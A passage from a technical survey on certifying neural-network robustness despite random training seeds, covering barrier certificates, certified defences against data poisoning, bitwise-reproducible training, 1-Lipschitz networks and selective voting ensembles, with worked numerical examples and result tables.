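A developer could train a separate $q$ from each of several seeds and combine them. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* recommends such mixtures for better predictions. To guarantee robustness, the developer would still have to estimate the variation between seeds from the sample of training runs. Suppose ten runs give ten narrow distributions, and $P_{\text{safe}}$ is at least 99% for six of them and close to zero for the other four. With 95% confidence, the developer could claim only that the next run has at least a 30% chance of producing a distribution with $P_{\text{safe}}\ge 99\%$. The developer would get the same 30% lower bound from six successes among ten ordinary networks.

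## Can the random training process itself be certified?

Researchers can use a function called a barrier certificate to prove that random training has at least a stated probability of ending with acceptable weights. But in the published experiments on neural networks, they checked their barriers only on sampled training runs, which weakens the guarantee. Other methods bound all the weights that training could reach, but only for a single fixed seed.

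### Training as a random process

Taheri and Zamani (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks*, treat training as a stochastic dynamical system, a process that moves from one state to the next by a fixed rule with a random element. The state is the list of weights. If $\theta_t$ are the weights after $t$ steps, $\mathcal D$ is the training data and $w_t$ is the randomness of one step, such as the choice of batch, then

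$$\theta_{t+1}=F(\theta_t,\mathcal D,w_t).$$

An attacker may also poison the training data by changing inputs by up to a chosen distance, called the poisoning radius. The unsafe set $U$ contains all weights that give a test accuracy below some threshold, and training should end outside $U$ after $T$ steps.

A barrier certificate for this problem is a function $B(\theta,t)$ that is never negative and meets three conditions:

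$$B(\theta,0)\le 1-\rho\quad\text{for all initial weights }\theta,$$

$$B(\theta,T)\ge 1\quad\text{for all }\theta\text{ in }U,$$

$$\mathbb E\big[B(\theta_{t+1},t+1)\,\big|\,\theta_t=\theta\big]\le B(\theta,t)\quad\text{for all }\theta,\text{ all steps and all allowed poisoning.}$$

The barrier is a risk score that starts low and never rises on average. Applying the last condition to each step in turn shows that the mean of $B(\theta_T,T)$ is at most $1-\rho$. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches 1 with a probability no greater than its mean, so

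$$\Pr[\theta_T\in U]\ \le\ \Pr[B(\theta_T,T)\ge 1]\ \le\ \mathbb E[B(\theta_T,T)]\ \le\ 1-\rho .$$

With $\rho=0.95$, the barrier starts at 0.05 or less, and training ends safely with probability at least 95%.

For example, suppose a network has one weight that starts at zero, and each of 20 steps raises or lowers it by 0.1 with equal probability. A final weight of 2 or more in magnitude is unsafe. Then

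$$B(\theta,t)=\frac{\theta^2+0.01\,(20-t)}{4}$$

is a barrier. It equals 0.05 at the start and at least 1 on unsafe final weights. Each step raises the average of $\theta^2$ by 0.01 and lowers the other term by the same amount, so the mean stays constant. The barrier proves a safety probability of 95%. The true probability is above 99.999%, because the weight reaches 2 or −2 only if all 20 steps go the same way.

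A barrier $B$ can't be lower than the exact probability that training ends unsafely from the current weights. The first condition requires $B(\theta_0,0) \le 1-\rho$ for all initial weights $\theta_0$, which is too strict for guarantees over random seeds. Suppose that 5% of initial weights always lead to failure and the others never do. A random run succeeds with probability 95%, but $B$ must be at least 1 at the bad starting points, so the theorem can't guarantee any positive probability of success. The proof would still work if only the *average* of $B(\theta_0,0)$ over random initial weights had to be at most $1-\rho$. In this example, that weaker condition would give the correct 95%.

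The state must also include everything that influences the next step. Optimisers such as Adam use a memory of earlier gradients. Many pipelines shuffle the data and use each example once per pass, so the next batch depends on which examples are left. For these pipelines, the barrier would also need the optimiser's memory and the remaining examples as inputs.

An older form of the theorem covers every step of the path, not only the last. Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, use a barrier that starts at 1 or less, is at least $\lambda$ on unsafe states and rises by at most $c$ per step on average. The system then avoids unsafe states for $H$ steps with probability at least $1-(1+cH)/\lambda$. This form does not suit accuracy guarantees, because a network with random initial weights is inaccurate and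 would count as unsafe from the start. Taheri and Zamani avoid this problem by applying the unsafe condition only at the final step.

### Learning a barrier and checking it on sampled runs

Finding a barrier by hand is impractical for a network with millions of weights, so Taheri and Zamani train a second neural network to serve as the barrier. *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure in more detail for a simpler, deterministic barrier, whose conditions involve no expectation or $\rho$. This barrier must be at most zero on initial weights and positive on unsafe ones, and no training step may raise it from zero or below to a positive value.

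The procedure has three stages:

1. Train between 1,500 and 5,000 networks from random initial weights, on data poisoned to different degrees, and label each final network as safe or unsafe by its test accuracy.
2. Train the barrier network, which takes a full list of weights as input. Its loss penalises every violation of the conditions on the sampled weights.
3. Train fresh networks and check the conditions on them with a scenario program.

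A scenario program is an optimisation problem that replaces infinitely many constraints with a random sample of them. The barrier is fixed at this stage, so the only unknown is the margin by which all the sampled conditions hold. The violation probability $v$ is the chance that a new scenario violates the conditions. The earlier binomial bound for a sample without failures gives an upper limit on $v$. If 1,800 fresh runs all pass, $v$ is at most about 0.5% with 99.99% confidence.

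The fresh runs are necessary because the barrier was fitted to the earlier ones. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) instead uses a compression-based bound. If a few of the sampled runs would have led to the same certificate on their own, the remaining runs can serve as a test, which could save a developer many training runs.

A developer also has to estimate an expectation in the 2026 barrier. Salamati and colleagues draw several random next states from each sampled state, average the barrier over them and add an allowance for error. For a neural network, this would mean repeating one training step with different batches. The resulting claim has a safety probability $\rho$ over the randomness of training, a violation probability $v$ over scenarios and a confidence level.

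The two probabilities combine easily if each scenario is a complete training run. If at most a share $v$ of runs ever reach weights where the step condition fails, training ends unsafely with probability at most $1-\rho+v$. With $\rho=0.95$ and $v=0.5\%$, this bound is 5.5%. But if each scenario is a single step, violations can accumulate. With a 0.5% chance of violation per step, every run of 1,000 steps could contain a violation.

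Taheri and colleagues (2025) check the initial and final weights of each run, plus one further training step from each, but skip the weights in between. Suppose training moves a weight $\theta$ from 0 to 4 in four equal steps, 4 is unsafe, and the barrier is $\theta-2.5$. The barrier is negative at 0 and 1 and positive at 4, so every sampled condition holds. The run still ends unsafely, because the barrier crosses zero between 2 and 3, which the check skips.

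Checking every step would close this gap, but it would also make the deterministic barrier unnecessary. Any run that meets the conditions at every step must end with a safe network, so a developer could count the safe final networks instead and get a bound at least as good.

A barrier offers more than counting only if someone proves the step condition for all weights at once. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) does this for continuous dynamical systems. Its loss covers whole sets of states, so a loss of zero is a proof. Doing the same for neural network training would mean covering a state space with one dimension per weight, or about 11 million dimensions for the largest networks in Taheri and colleagues' experiments.

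### What the experiments certify

Taheri and Zamani tested their probabilistic method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a data set of photographed house numbers. The results below for the same data sets come from the 2025 paper, so they concern the deterministic barrier. The confidence level is 99.99%.

| Data set and network | Training images poisoned | Required accuracy | Largest radius safe in sampled runs | Certified radius | Violation probability |
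|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 100% | 90% | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.5% |
| SVHN, fully connected | 10% | 80% | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.6% |
| SVHN, ResNet | 90% | 75% | 1.21 | 0.92 | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 20% | 70% | 0.61 | 0.52 | 1.5% |

The radii for the ResNets use Euclidean distance and the others use the $L_\infty$ norm, so they are not comparable.

Taheri and colleagues call the certificates tight because the certified radii are close to the largest radii that were safe in sampled runs. This closeness does not show how near a certified radius is to the true limit for the strongest attack, because the search starts from the largest radius that was safe in sampled runs and reduces it only until the sampled check passes.

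Checking the barrier only on samples also weakens the claim about attackers. An exact barrier would cover every allowed poisoning, but the violation probability applies only to poisoned data sets drawn at random from the researchers' own attack procedures. A real attacker would look for a rare data set that the sample missed and for which the barrier fails.

This complicates their comparison with RAB, a defence against poisoning that uses randomised smoothing. On MNIST, with a required accuracy of 80%, they certified a radius of 0.15 against a backdoor attack, compared with 0.10 for RAB. But RAB's smoothing covers every perturbation within its radius, so their larger radius is not clearly the better guarantee.

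The reported computing time is also hard to interpret. The procedure requires 2,600 trained networks for the CIFAR-10 ResNet and reportedly took 81 minutes on four GPUs, or about 7 GPU-seconds per network. Either the training runs were very short or the reported time omits some of them.

### From test accuracy to local robustness

Both papers certify test accuracy under bounded data poisoning, which is a different property from local robustness. The 2025 paper also includes certificates for altered test images, but Taheri and colleagues found the alterations with attacks, and surviving an attack does not prove robustness.

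Certifying local robustness would require an unsafe set containing all weights for which the network is not robust at $x^*$, or for which its certified fraction is below a threshold. A developer interested only in the effect of seeds could set the poisoning radius to zero. A verifier would have to label each sampled final network, counting timeouts as unsafe. At Le and Cao's limit of five minutes per input, checking 1,800 networks on 100 inputs each could take 625 days on one machine.

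The barrier might also be harder to learn. Accuracy is an average over thousands of images, so it usually changes little when the weights change slightly. But a tiny change in the weights can make the network lose robustness at one input, and the barrier network would have to recognise such cases from the weights alone.

### Bounding every reachable set of weights

In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), Sosnin, Müller and colleagues introduced Abstract Gradient Training, a deterministic method that calculates a box containing the final weights for every allowed version of the training data. It starts from known initial weights. At each step, it bounds the gradients over all weights in the current box and all allowed changes to the data, then uses these bounds to calculate the next box. After the last step, it bounds the outputs of every network in the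 final box. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends the method to differential privacy and to unlearning, the removal of training examples' influence on a network.

No sampling is involved, so a proof over the final box holds against every allowed attack. The disadvantage is that the boxes can grow much faster than the set of weights that training can really reach. Consider a model with one weight that predicts $\theta x$, trained on a single example with $x=1$ and label 2. With the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-2)^2$ and a learning rate of 0.5, each step is

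$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-0.5\,(\theta_t-2).$$

Each step halves the weight's distance to 2, whatever the starting point. If the initial weight can be anywhere from −1 to 1, every run is within 0.003 of 2 after ten steps. But interval arithmetic treats the two appearances of $\theta_t$ in the update as unrelated, so the box becomes 1.5 times as wide at each step and grows from width 2 to width 115 after ten steps. A fixed initial weight avoids this because the box starts as a single point and stays one unless an attacker can change the data.

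Poisoning makes the box grow even with a fixed seed. If the attacker can move the label by up to 0.2, the box is about 23 wide after ten steps, although the reachable weights span less than 0.4. Clipping, which limits the size of the gradients, slows this growth. With gradients clipped to between −1 and 1, each step in the example can widen the box by at most 1.

Tighter arithmetic alone would not let a certificate cover random initialisation in a real network. Initial weights usually come from a range centred on zero, so a box around all of them contains the network whose weights are all zero. Gradient descent cannot train this network's hidden layers, because all their values and gradients are zero. It changes only the constants added to the final scores, so the trained network gives every input the same label. Random initialisation practically never produces the all-zero network, but a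 deterministic bound over the box has to include it. The bound therefore cannot prove high accuracy, or that inputs from different classes robustly receive their correct labels.

Random data order would also widen the boxes. If the example had two training labels, 1 and 3, in random order, each step's bound would have to allow for both. This would create as much uncertainty as letting an attacker move a label of 2 by 1 in either direction.

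### Exact certification for one seed

*MIBP-Cert* (2024) obtains tighter bounds by solving an optimisation problem for each training step. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) expresses the data changes, all training steps and the final test as one problem. Yes-or-no variables record which examples the attacker alters and which ReLUs are on, and the weights after each step are variables too. Every solution the solver finds is a working attack, and every upper bound on the damage is a certificate. If the damage from the best attack found equals the upper bound, the answer is exact.

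Sosnin and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to a specific random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the data order. They add that Abstract Gradient Training and MIBP-Cert rely on the same assumption.

Even for one seed, the exact method is currently limited to very small problems. The experiments use models with a single linear layer, trained on at most 320 examples. With 100 synthetic training examples, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when fewer than six labels were altered. When six or more were altered, it still produced valid bounds. The earlier methods could not certify any accuracy above 0% in these experiments.

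The initial weights could become variables in the same problem, and the solver would then search for the worst seed and the worst poisoning together. The data order would be harder to include. In one experiment, 80 training examples arrive in four batches of 20, so each pass through the data has about $2\times10^{45}$ possible sequences of batches. Choosing a batch for every example would add 320 yes-or-no variables per pass.

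A more practical option is to repeat a fixed-seed method for a random sample of seeds. If certification succeeds for 59 seeds out of 59, then with 95% confidence

$$\Pr_S\big[\text{for every allowed poisoning, the final network is safe}\big]\ \ge\ 0.95 .$$

This claim is deterministic about the attacker and probabilistic about the seed. It covers an attacker who knows the seed, because the event whose probability is bounded includes the condition "every allowed poisoning". The barrier's scenario check does not support such a claim, because it samples both the seed and the poisoning.

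### A guarantee over data sets with the seed fixed

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, use Abstract Gradient Training to bound the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's average loss on new data and on its training data. They calculate which weights training could reach if up to $k$ of the $n$ training examples were different, and how much the loss could vary among those weights. They then discount the result for each $k$ by a factor $e^{-\gamma k}$ and take the largest value, $Q$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set,

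$$\text{expected gap}\ \le\ Q\cdot\exp\!\left(\gamma\sqrt{\tfrac n2\ln\tfrac1\delta}+\tfrac{n\gamma^2}{8}\right).$$

With their default of $\gamma=1/\sqrt n$ and $\delta=0.05$, the exponential factor is about 3.9 for any number of examples.

The probability here is taken over data sets, and the expected gap is averaged over data sets for one seed. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker assume that all randomness in the algorithm is "realized and fixed independently" of the data. A developer can therefore use any seed chosen in advance, but choosing the seed that performs best on the data would violate the assumption.

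The boxes would have to start from all possible initial weights to cover random initialisation as well. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker warn that even with fixed initial weights, their bounds can become useless for deep networks or long training. Their largest experiments certify only the training of a small classifier on top of an existing language model.

### Voting and added noise

The proof behind partition-based certificates requires fixed seeds. As Taheri and colleagues explain, the developer splits the training data into separate subsets, trains one network on each and lets the networks vote. An attacker who alters one example affects only one subset and so can change only one vote. This argument requires the other networks to be exactly the same as they would have been without the attack, so the developer fixes their seeds to make training deterministic.

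Suppose 50 networks give 35 votes to class A, 10 to class B and 5 to other classes. Each altered example can move at most one vote from A to B. After 12 alterations, A still wins by 23 votes to 22, so the certificate covers 12 altered examples. With other seeds, the same data might produce 31 votes for A and 14 for B, and the certificate would cover only eight.

Differential privacy relies on random training instead. The developer adds noise to the gradients so that changing one training example has little effect on the distribution of trained networks. The simplest form guarantees that such a change multiplies the probability of any set of networks by at most a fixed factor. If this factor is 1.5 and 1% of networks trained on the original data are unsafe, at most 1.5% are unsafe after one example changes, and at most 7.6% after five.

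This guarantee covers the random training process and can apply to any property, including local robustness. But it limits only how much the probability can change, so the developer still has to establish the initial 1% by sampling. Taheri and colleagues also note that the method may require substantial noise, which can reduce accuracy on clean data.

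## Can a guarantee be made independent of the seed?

Some properties follow from the architecture alone and so hold for every seed, but a certified radius at a particular input usually does not. Developers can fix the seed to make one network repeatable, or combine the predictions of several networks by voting to reduce the influence of any one seed.

### Repeating a training run exactly

A developer who saves the trained weights can keep using their certificate without repeating the training run. Repeating the run lets other people check that the weights came from the stated data, code and seed. Rounding differences can grow during training, so the repeated run has to match the original in every bit.

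Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, distinguish determinism from bitwise reproducibility. A deterministic computation gives the same result every time on the same machine. A bitwise reproducible one gives exactly the same result on different hardware, which the "deterministic mode" of most machine-learning software does not ensure. They trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters so that anyone can repeat a single training step on an ordinary computer and compare the result with the published record. This required them to control five things:

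- **The order of additions.** Every device adds up long sums in the same order.
- **Combined operations.** Some chips calculate $a\times b+c$ with one rounding and others with two. With three significant digits, $1.23\times1.23-1.51$ gives 0.0029 if the chip rounds once, but 0 if it first rounds the product to 1.51. Donaghy and colleagues always round twice.
- **Numbers very close to zero.** Apple's graphics processors replace them with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. The training code sets them to zero everywhere.
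- **Random numbers.** The same seed gives different sequences on different kinds of chip. The training code therefore calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence.
- **The order of the data.** In ordinary software, this can change with the number of machines. Donaghy and colleagues define one sequence for the whole run and only then divide it among the machines.

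The slowdown depends on how much has to match. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), fixing the order of additions reduces the speed of matrix multiplication by about 20%. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) cites a loss of speed of up to 37.9% for one step of training attention layers, the main component of language models. Matching results across different hardware has slowed training much more. *CertiSum* (2026) reports that Donaghy and colleagues' approach takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary 16-bit training.

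*CertiSum* also introduces a method for 4-bit arithmetic that requires less computation. The method checks during training which of the chip's fast results are exact and recalculates only the others. Exact results do not depend on the order of the additions. With this method, training an eight-billion-parameter model gave identical results on AMD and Nvidia chips.

None of this shows that the pipeline is reliable. Suppose a developer draws one seed at random and the resulting network passes verification. The earlier formula $p\ge0.05^{1/n}$ with $n=1$ gives a lower bound of 5% on the pipeline's success probability. Repeating the run with the same seed adds no information, because it is still one draw. Even the 5% bound is unjustified if the developer chose the seed because it worked.

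Fixing the seed also does not protect against small changes in the data. Black and colleagues trained networks that differed only in which one training example was missing. When they compared 24 such networks, at least two disagreed on 3.1% of the test points for Taiwanese credit data and on 26.2% for German Credit.

### Limiting sensitivity through the architecture

A network is 1-Lipschitz if its outputs for any two inputs are never farther apart than the inputs. A stack of 1-Lipschitz layers is itself 1-Lipschitz, so developers can constrain each layer separately. A linear layer with weight matrix $W$ stretches distances by at most the largest singular value of $W$, so it is 1-Lipschitz if this value is at most 1. ReLU never increases distances, so it needs no constraint.

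*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to impose this limit. Adding a penalty to the loss only pushes the weights towards the limit, so whether they satisfy it can depend on the training run. Other methods calculate $W$ from unconstrained numbers with a formula whose result always satisfies the limit, or use an optimiser that keeps $W$ within the set of allowed matrices at every step. A guarantee that covers every seed requires one of these stricter methods.

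One such formula is $W=\exp(\theta-\theta^\top)$, where $\exp$ is the matrix exponential and $\theta$ is any square matrix. For a 2-by-2 matrix,

$$\theta=\begin{pmatrix}a&b\\c&d\end{pmatrix}\quad\Rightarrow\quad W=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\varphi&-\sin\varphi\\\sin\varphi&\cos\varphi\end{pmatrix},\qquad \varphi=c-b .$$

This $W$ is a rotation, which leaves all distances unchanged. Training can choose any four numbers, and the layer is still 1-Lipschitz.

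The certified radius is again the margin divided by the rate at which the margin can change. For a 1-Lipschitz network, this rate is at most $\sqrt2$ in Euclidean distance for every seed, but the margin still varies between seeds. At the common test radius of 36/255, about 0.14, a network needs a margin of about 0.2 to be certified.

No positive radius can hold at $x^*$ for every setting of the weights, because changing the output biases can make the top two classes tie at $x^*$ without affecting the Lipschitz bound. Brau and colleagues therefore stress that training has to produce large margins, and they describe losses designed to do this.

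The constraint does make a probabilistic guarantee over seeds much cheaper. Let $m_S(x^*)$ be the margin of the network from random state $S$. Then

$$\Pr_S\big[R(\theta_S)\big]\ \ge\ \Pr_S\big[m_S(x^*)>\sqrt2\,\varepsilon\big].$$

The left side covers every input in the ball, while the right side depends only on the centre. A developer checking 59 networks still has to train them all, but can then evaluate each one once instead of running a verifier. This constraint rules out the earlier networks with narrow dips, whose margins had slopes of 40.

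### Recent results for 1-Lipschitz networks

The latest 1-Lipschitz networks certify a larger share of images than their predecessors. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, compare their design with earlier ones, including BRONet, which other researchers published in 2025. The figures below are certified accuracies at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, without artificially generated training images:

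| Data set | BRONet (%) | LipNeXt, 64 million weights (%) | Largest LipNeXt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.6 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.2 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 29.0 | 32.0 | 35.0 |
| ImageNet | 37.6 | not reported | 41.2 |

The largest version of LipNeXt has 256 million weights on the first three data sets and two billion on ImageNet, while BRONet has fewer than 90 million on each data set. With generated training images, BRONet reaches 40.7% on ImageNet, which removes most of LipNeXt's lead there.

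Hu and colleagues' main results give one figure per model, with no spread between seeds. In recent measurements of networks trained with interval bounds, the standard deviation between seeds was up to 0.5 points. If the spread is similar for BRONet and LipNeXt, chance could easily explain the 0.6-point difference between BRONet and the smaller LipNeXt on CIFAR-10, but not the larger LipNeXt's 6-point lead on Tiny-ImageNet. Training 1-Lipschitz networks repeatedly with different seeds would show how much their certified accuracy varies.

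The Lipschitz limit is also only as reliable as the code that calculates it. Some programs estimate a layer's largest singular value with the power method, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping too early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues cite a formal check that found exploitable flaws in the reference code for GloRo, another Lipschitz-based method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although an even larger share had adversarial examples within that radius.

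LipNeXt has a smaller version of this problem. Its optimiser uses an approximate matrix exponential, corrects the accumulated error once per epoch, and works in 16-bit arithmetic. The claim that every seed gives a 1-Lipschitz network is therefore strictly true only in exact arithmetic. A cautious developer would calculate an upper bound on each layer's largest singular value after training.

The approach does not yet extend well to language models. These are usually transformers, whose standard attention layers have no Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

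### Properties that hold in full for every seed

Monotonicity can be guaranteed for every seed without relying on a learned margin. A loan score is monotone in income if a higher income never lowers it. If a ReLU network calculates each of its weights as $e^{\theta}$ from a trainable number $\theta$, all the weights are positive, so raising an input never lowers the score. This is true before, during and after training.

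Khodagholi, Karimi and Yousefi (2026), in *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers*, prove a similar property for a layer that divides a limited resource among competitors. If $M$ is the total amount and $f$ is the amount left over, the layer solves

$$M=f+\sum_j x_j\,\sigma_j(f),\qquad \sigma_j(f)=\frac{f}{K_j+f},$$

where $x_j$ is the abundance of competitor $j$, and a smaller $K_j$ means that it binds the resource more strongly. Differentiating gives

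$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}=-\frac{\sigma_k(f)}{1+\sum_j x_j\,\sigma_j'(f)}<0 ,$$

so adding more of any competitor always leaves less of the resource. For example, take $M=2$ and a single competitor whose abundance doubles from 1 to 2. The remainder falls from 1.41 to 1.00 if $K=1$, and from 1.65 to 1.37 if $K=3$. Training can change the size of the effect but not its direction. With several interacting resource pools, Khodagholi and colleagues need further conditions on how the pools affect each other.

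Monotonicity can make a classifier's local robustness easy to check. If a two-class score never falls when any input number rises, its minimum over an $L_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is at the corner where every number is lower by $\varepsilon$. A single evaluation at that corner shows whether a positive decision is robust. Monotonicity alone does not make the classifier robust, so the result can still differ between seeds.

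### Voting across seeds

Black and colleagues start from the mode predictor, a classifier without a seed that gives each input its mode prediction, the most common label across seeds:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_y\ \Pr_S\big[\mathcal P(S)\text{ gives label }y\text{ at }x\big].$$

The mode predictor is a fixed function, though not necessarily an accurate one. If most networks misclassify an input, so does the mode predictor. Nobody can calculate it exactly, so Black and colleagues approximate it with a selective ensemble of $n$ networks trained from independent random states.

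To classify an input, the ensemble counts the votes $n_A$ and $n_B$ for the two leading labels. It then applies a two-sided binomial test, which asks how often fair coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven:

$$p=2\sum_{j=n_A}^{n_A+n_B}\binom{n_A+n_B}{j}\,2^{-(n_A+n_B)} .$$

If $p\le\alpha$, for a chosen error limit $\alpha$, the ensemble returns the leading label. Otherwise it abstains. With ten networks and $\alpha=0.05$, a vote of 9–1 passes and a vote of 8–2 does not:

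$$p_{9\text{–}1}=\frac{2(10+1)}{1024}\approx0.021,\qquad p_{8\text{–}2}=\frac{2(45+10+1)}{1024}\approx0.109 .$$

An ensemble of five networks always abstains at this level, because even a unanimous vote has $p=2/32\approx0.063$. With 20 networks, a 15-to-5 vote is enough ($p\approx0.041$), so larger ensembles can tolerate more disagreement.

Theorem 4.1 of the paper states that, for every fixed input $x$,

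$$\Pr_{S_1,\dots,S_n}\big[\text{the ensemble returns a label other than }g(x)\big]\le\alpha .$$

When there are only two labels and B is the mode, each network votes for A with probability at most one half. The probability that A gets at least nine of ten votes is then at most $11/1024\approx1.1\%$, below the permitted 5%. For more than two labels, Black and colleagues rely on a theorem by Hung and Fithian about identifying the most common category from a sample.

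Abstention does not count as an error in this theorem, so an ensemble that always abstained would satisfy it. The bound on disagreement between two ensembles therefore includes $\beta$, an upper limit on the average abstention rate. The two ensembles can give different answers only if at least one of them abstains or returns a label other than the mode. Adding the probabilities of these four events gives

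$$\Pr[\text{the two ensembles differ}]\ \le\ \alpha+\alpha+\beta+\beta=2(\alpha+\beta),$$

averaged over inputs. An abstention by only one ensemble counts as a difference here. If both return a label, that label can differ only when at least one departs from the mode, which has probability at most $2\alpha$.

### Results on seven data sets

Black and colleagues compared 24 ensembles of each size on the five tabular data sets and ten on the two image data sets. The results below are for networks that differed only in their initial weights. The first column of figures gives the share of test inputs on which at least two single networks disagreed. Abstentions count as errors in the accuracy figures for selective ensembles.

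| Data set | Single networks disagree (%) | Ten networks abstain (%) | Twenty networks abstain (%) | Accuracy, selective ten (%) | Accuracy, ordinary vote of ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 57.0 | 29.1 | 16.5 | 57.6 | 74.6 |
| Adult | 8.7 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 82.0 | 84.3 |
| Seizure (brain recordings) | 6.0 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 96.0 | 97.5 |
| Warfarin (drug doses) | 9.8 | 5.0 | 3.1 | 66.0 | 68.8 |
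| Taiwanese credit | 8.2 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 80.0 | 82.2 |
| FashionMNIST | 6.1 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 88.8 | 92.0 |
| Colon (tissue images) | 3.7 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 91.4 | 92.8 |

For ensembles of ten or more, the reported disagreement was zero on every data set, though this presumably leaves out cases in which only one ensemble abstained. The theoretical bounds with ten networks are much higher, at $2(0.05+0.039)\approx18\%$ for Taiwanese credit and 68% for German Credit.

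This consistency requires ten times as much training and ten times as much computation per prediction. On German Credit, more than a quarter of applicants would also get no answer, and the developer would have to deal with those cases.

### Certified voting over a ball

Theorem 4.1 is a pointwise claim, so it does not protect against an attacker who can see the trained networks. To protect against such an attacker, the developer can combine the vote with certificates for the individual networks.

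Suppose a verifier proves that nine of the ten networks give label A at every input in the $\varepsilon$-ball around $x^*$. The worst possible vote in the ball is then 9–1 for A, which passes the test, so this ensemble returns A throughout the ball. In general, $c$ certificates for the same label are enough if a vote of $c$ to $n-c$ passes, because splitting the remaining votes among several labels or giving some of them to A only lowers $p$.

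With eight certificates for A, the other two networks might both vote for B somewhere in the ball, which would make the ensemble abstain but not return B. Two certificates for A are enough to prevent it from returning B, because B would then have at most eight votes against two. The developer therefore needs far fewer certificates to rule out a wrong label than to rule out abstention.

Nine certificates are sufficient but not necessary. The ten networks with narrow dips vote at least 9–1 for A throughout the ball, although none of them is robust.

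Requiring nine certificates can lower the certified fraction. If each network has a certificate at 80% of inputs and the failures are independent, at least nine networks have one at 38% of inputs. But if each has a certificate at 90% of inputs and no two networks fail at the same input, the ensemble has a certificate at every input, provided the labels agree.

The guarantee depends on how the networks are combined. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, studied cascades, which try networks in a fixed order and use the label from the first one that has a certificate at the current input. Earlier researchers had treated the cascade as certified whenever that network was. But if only the second network has a certificate at $x$, for label A, the first network may still have a certificate for label B at a nearby input, where the cascade would switch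 to B. The cascade's certificate at $x$ is then false, even though both networks' certificates are valid.

In one experiment, a cascade's accuracy under attack fell to 11%, although its certified accuracy was 97%. Mangal and colleagues prove that weighted voting can avoid this error because every network's vote counts at every input.

### What a second ensemble inherits

A second ensemble trained from new seeds needs its own certificate, but the nine successes are evidence about the pipeline. Suppose the developer chose $x^*$, $\varepsilon$ and label A before training. Let $q$ be the probability that a network from the pipeline gets a certificate for A over this ball. Nine successes out of ten give $q\ge0.61$ with 95% confidence, by the Clopper–Pearson bound.

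If this bound is correct, more than half of all networks return A at every input in the ball, so the mode predictor does too. The mode predictor has no seed, although the evidence for this claim comes from a random sample. With eight successes, the bound would be 0.49, just too low to support the claim.

The same bound gives little assurance that the second ensemble will also get at least nine certificates, since the probability is only about 5% at $q=0.61$. Even at $q=0.9$, about 26% of new ensembles would have fewer than nine. For a 95% chance of at least nine, $q$ must be about 0.963, and demonstrating a $q$ that high with 95% confidence would take 80 networks without a failure.

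It is much easier to support a weaker guarantee that the second ensemble will either return A or abstain at every point in the ball. This holds if at least two of its members have certificates for A, which has a probability of more than 99.8% at $q=0.61$. So after nine successes out of ten, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the weaker guarantee has a more than 99.8% chance of holding for a new ensemble.
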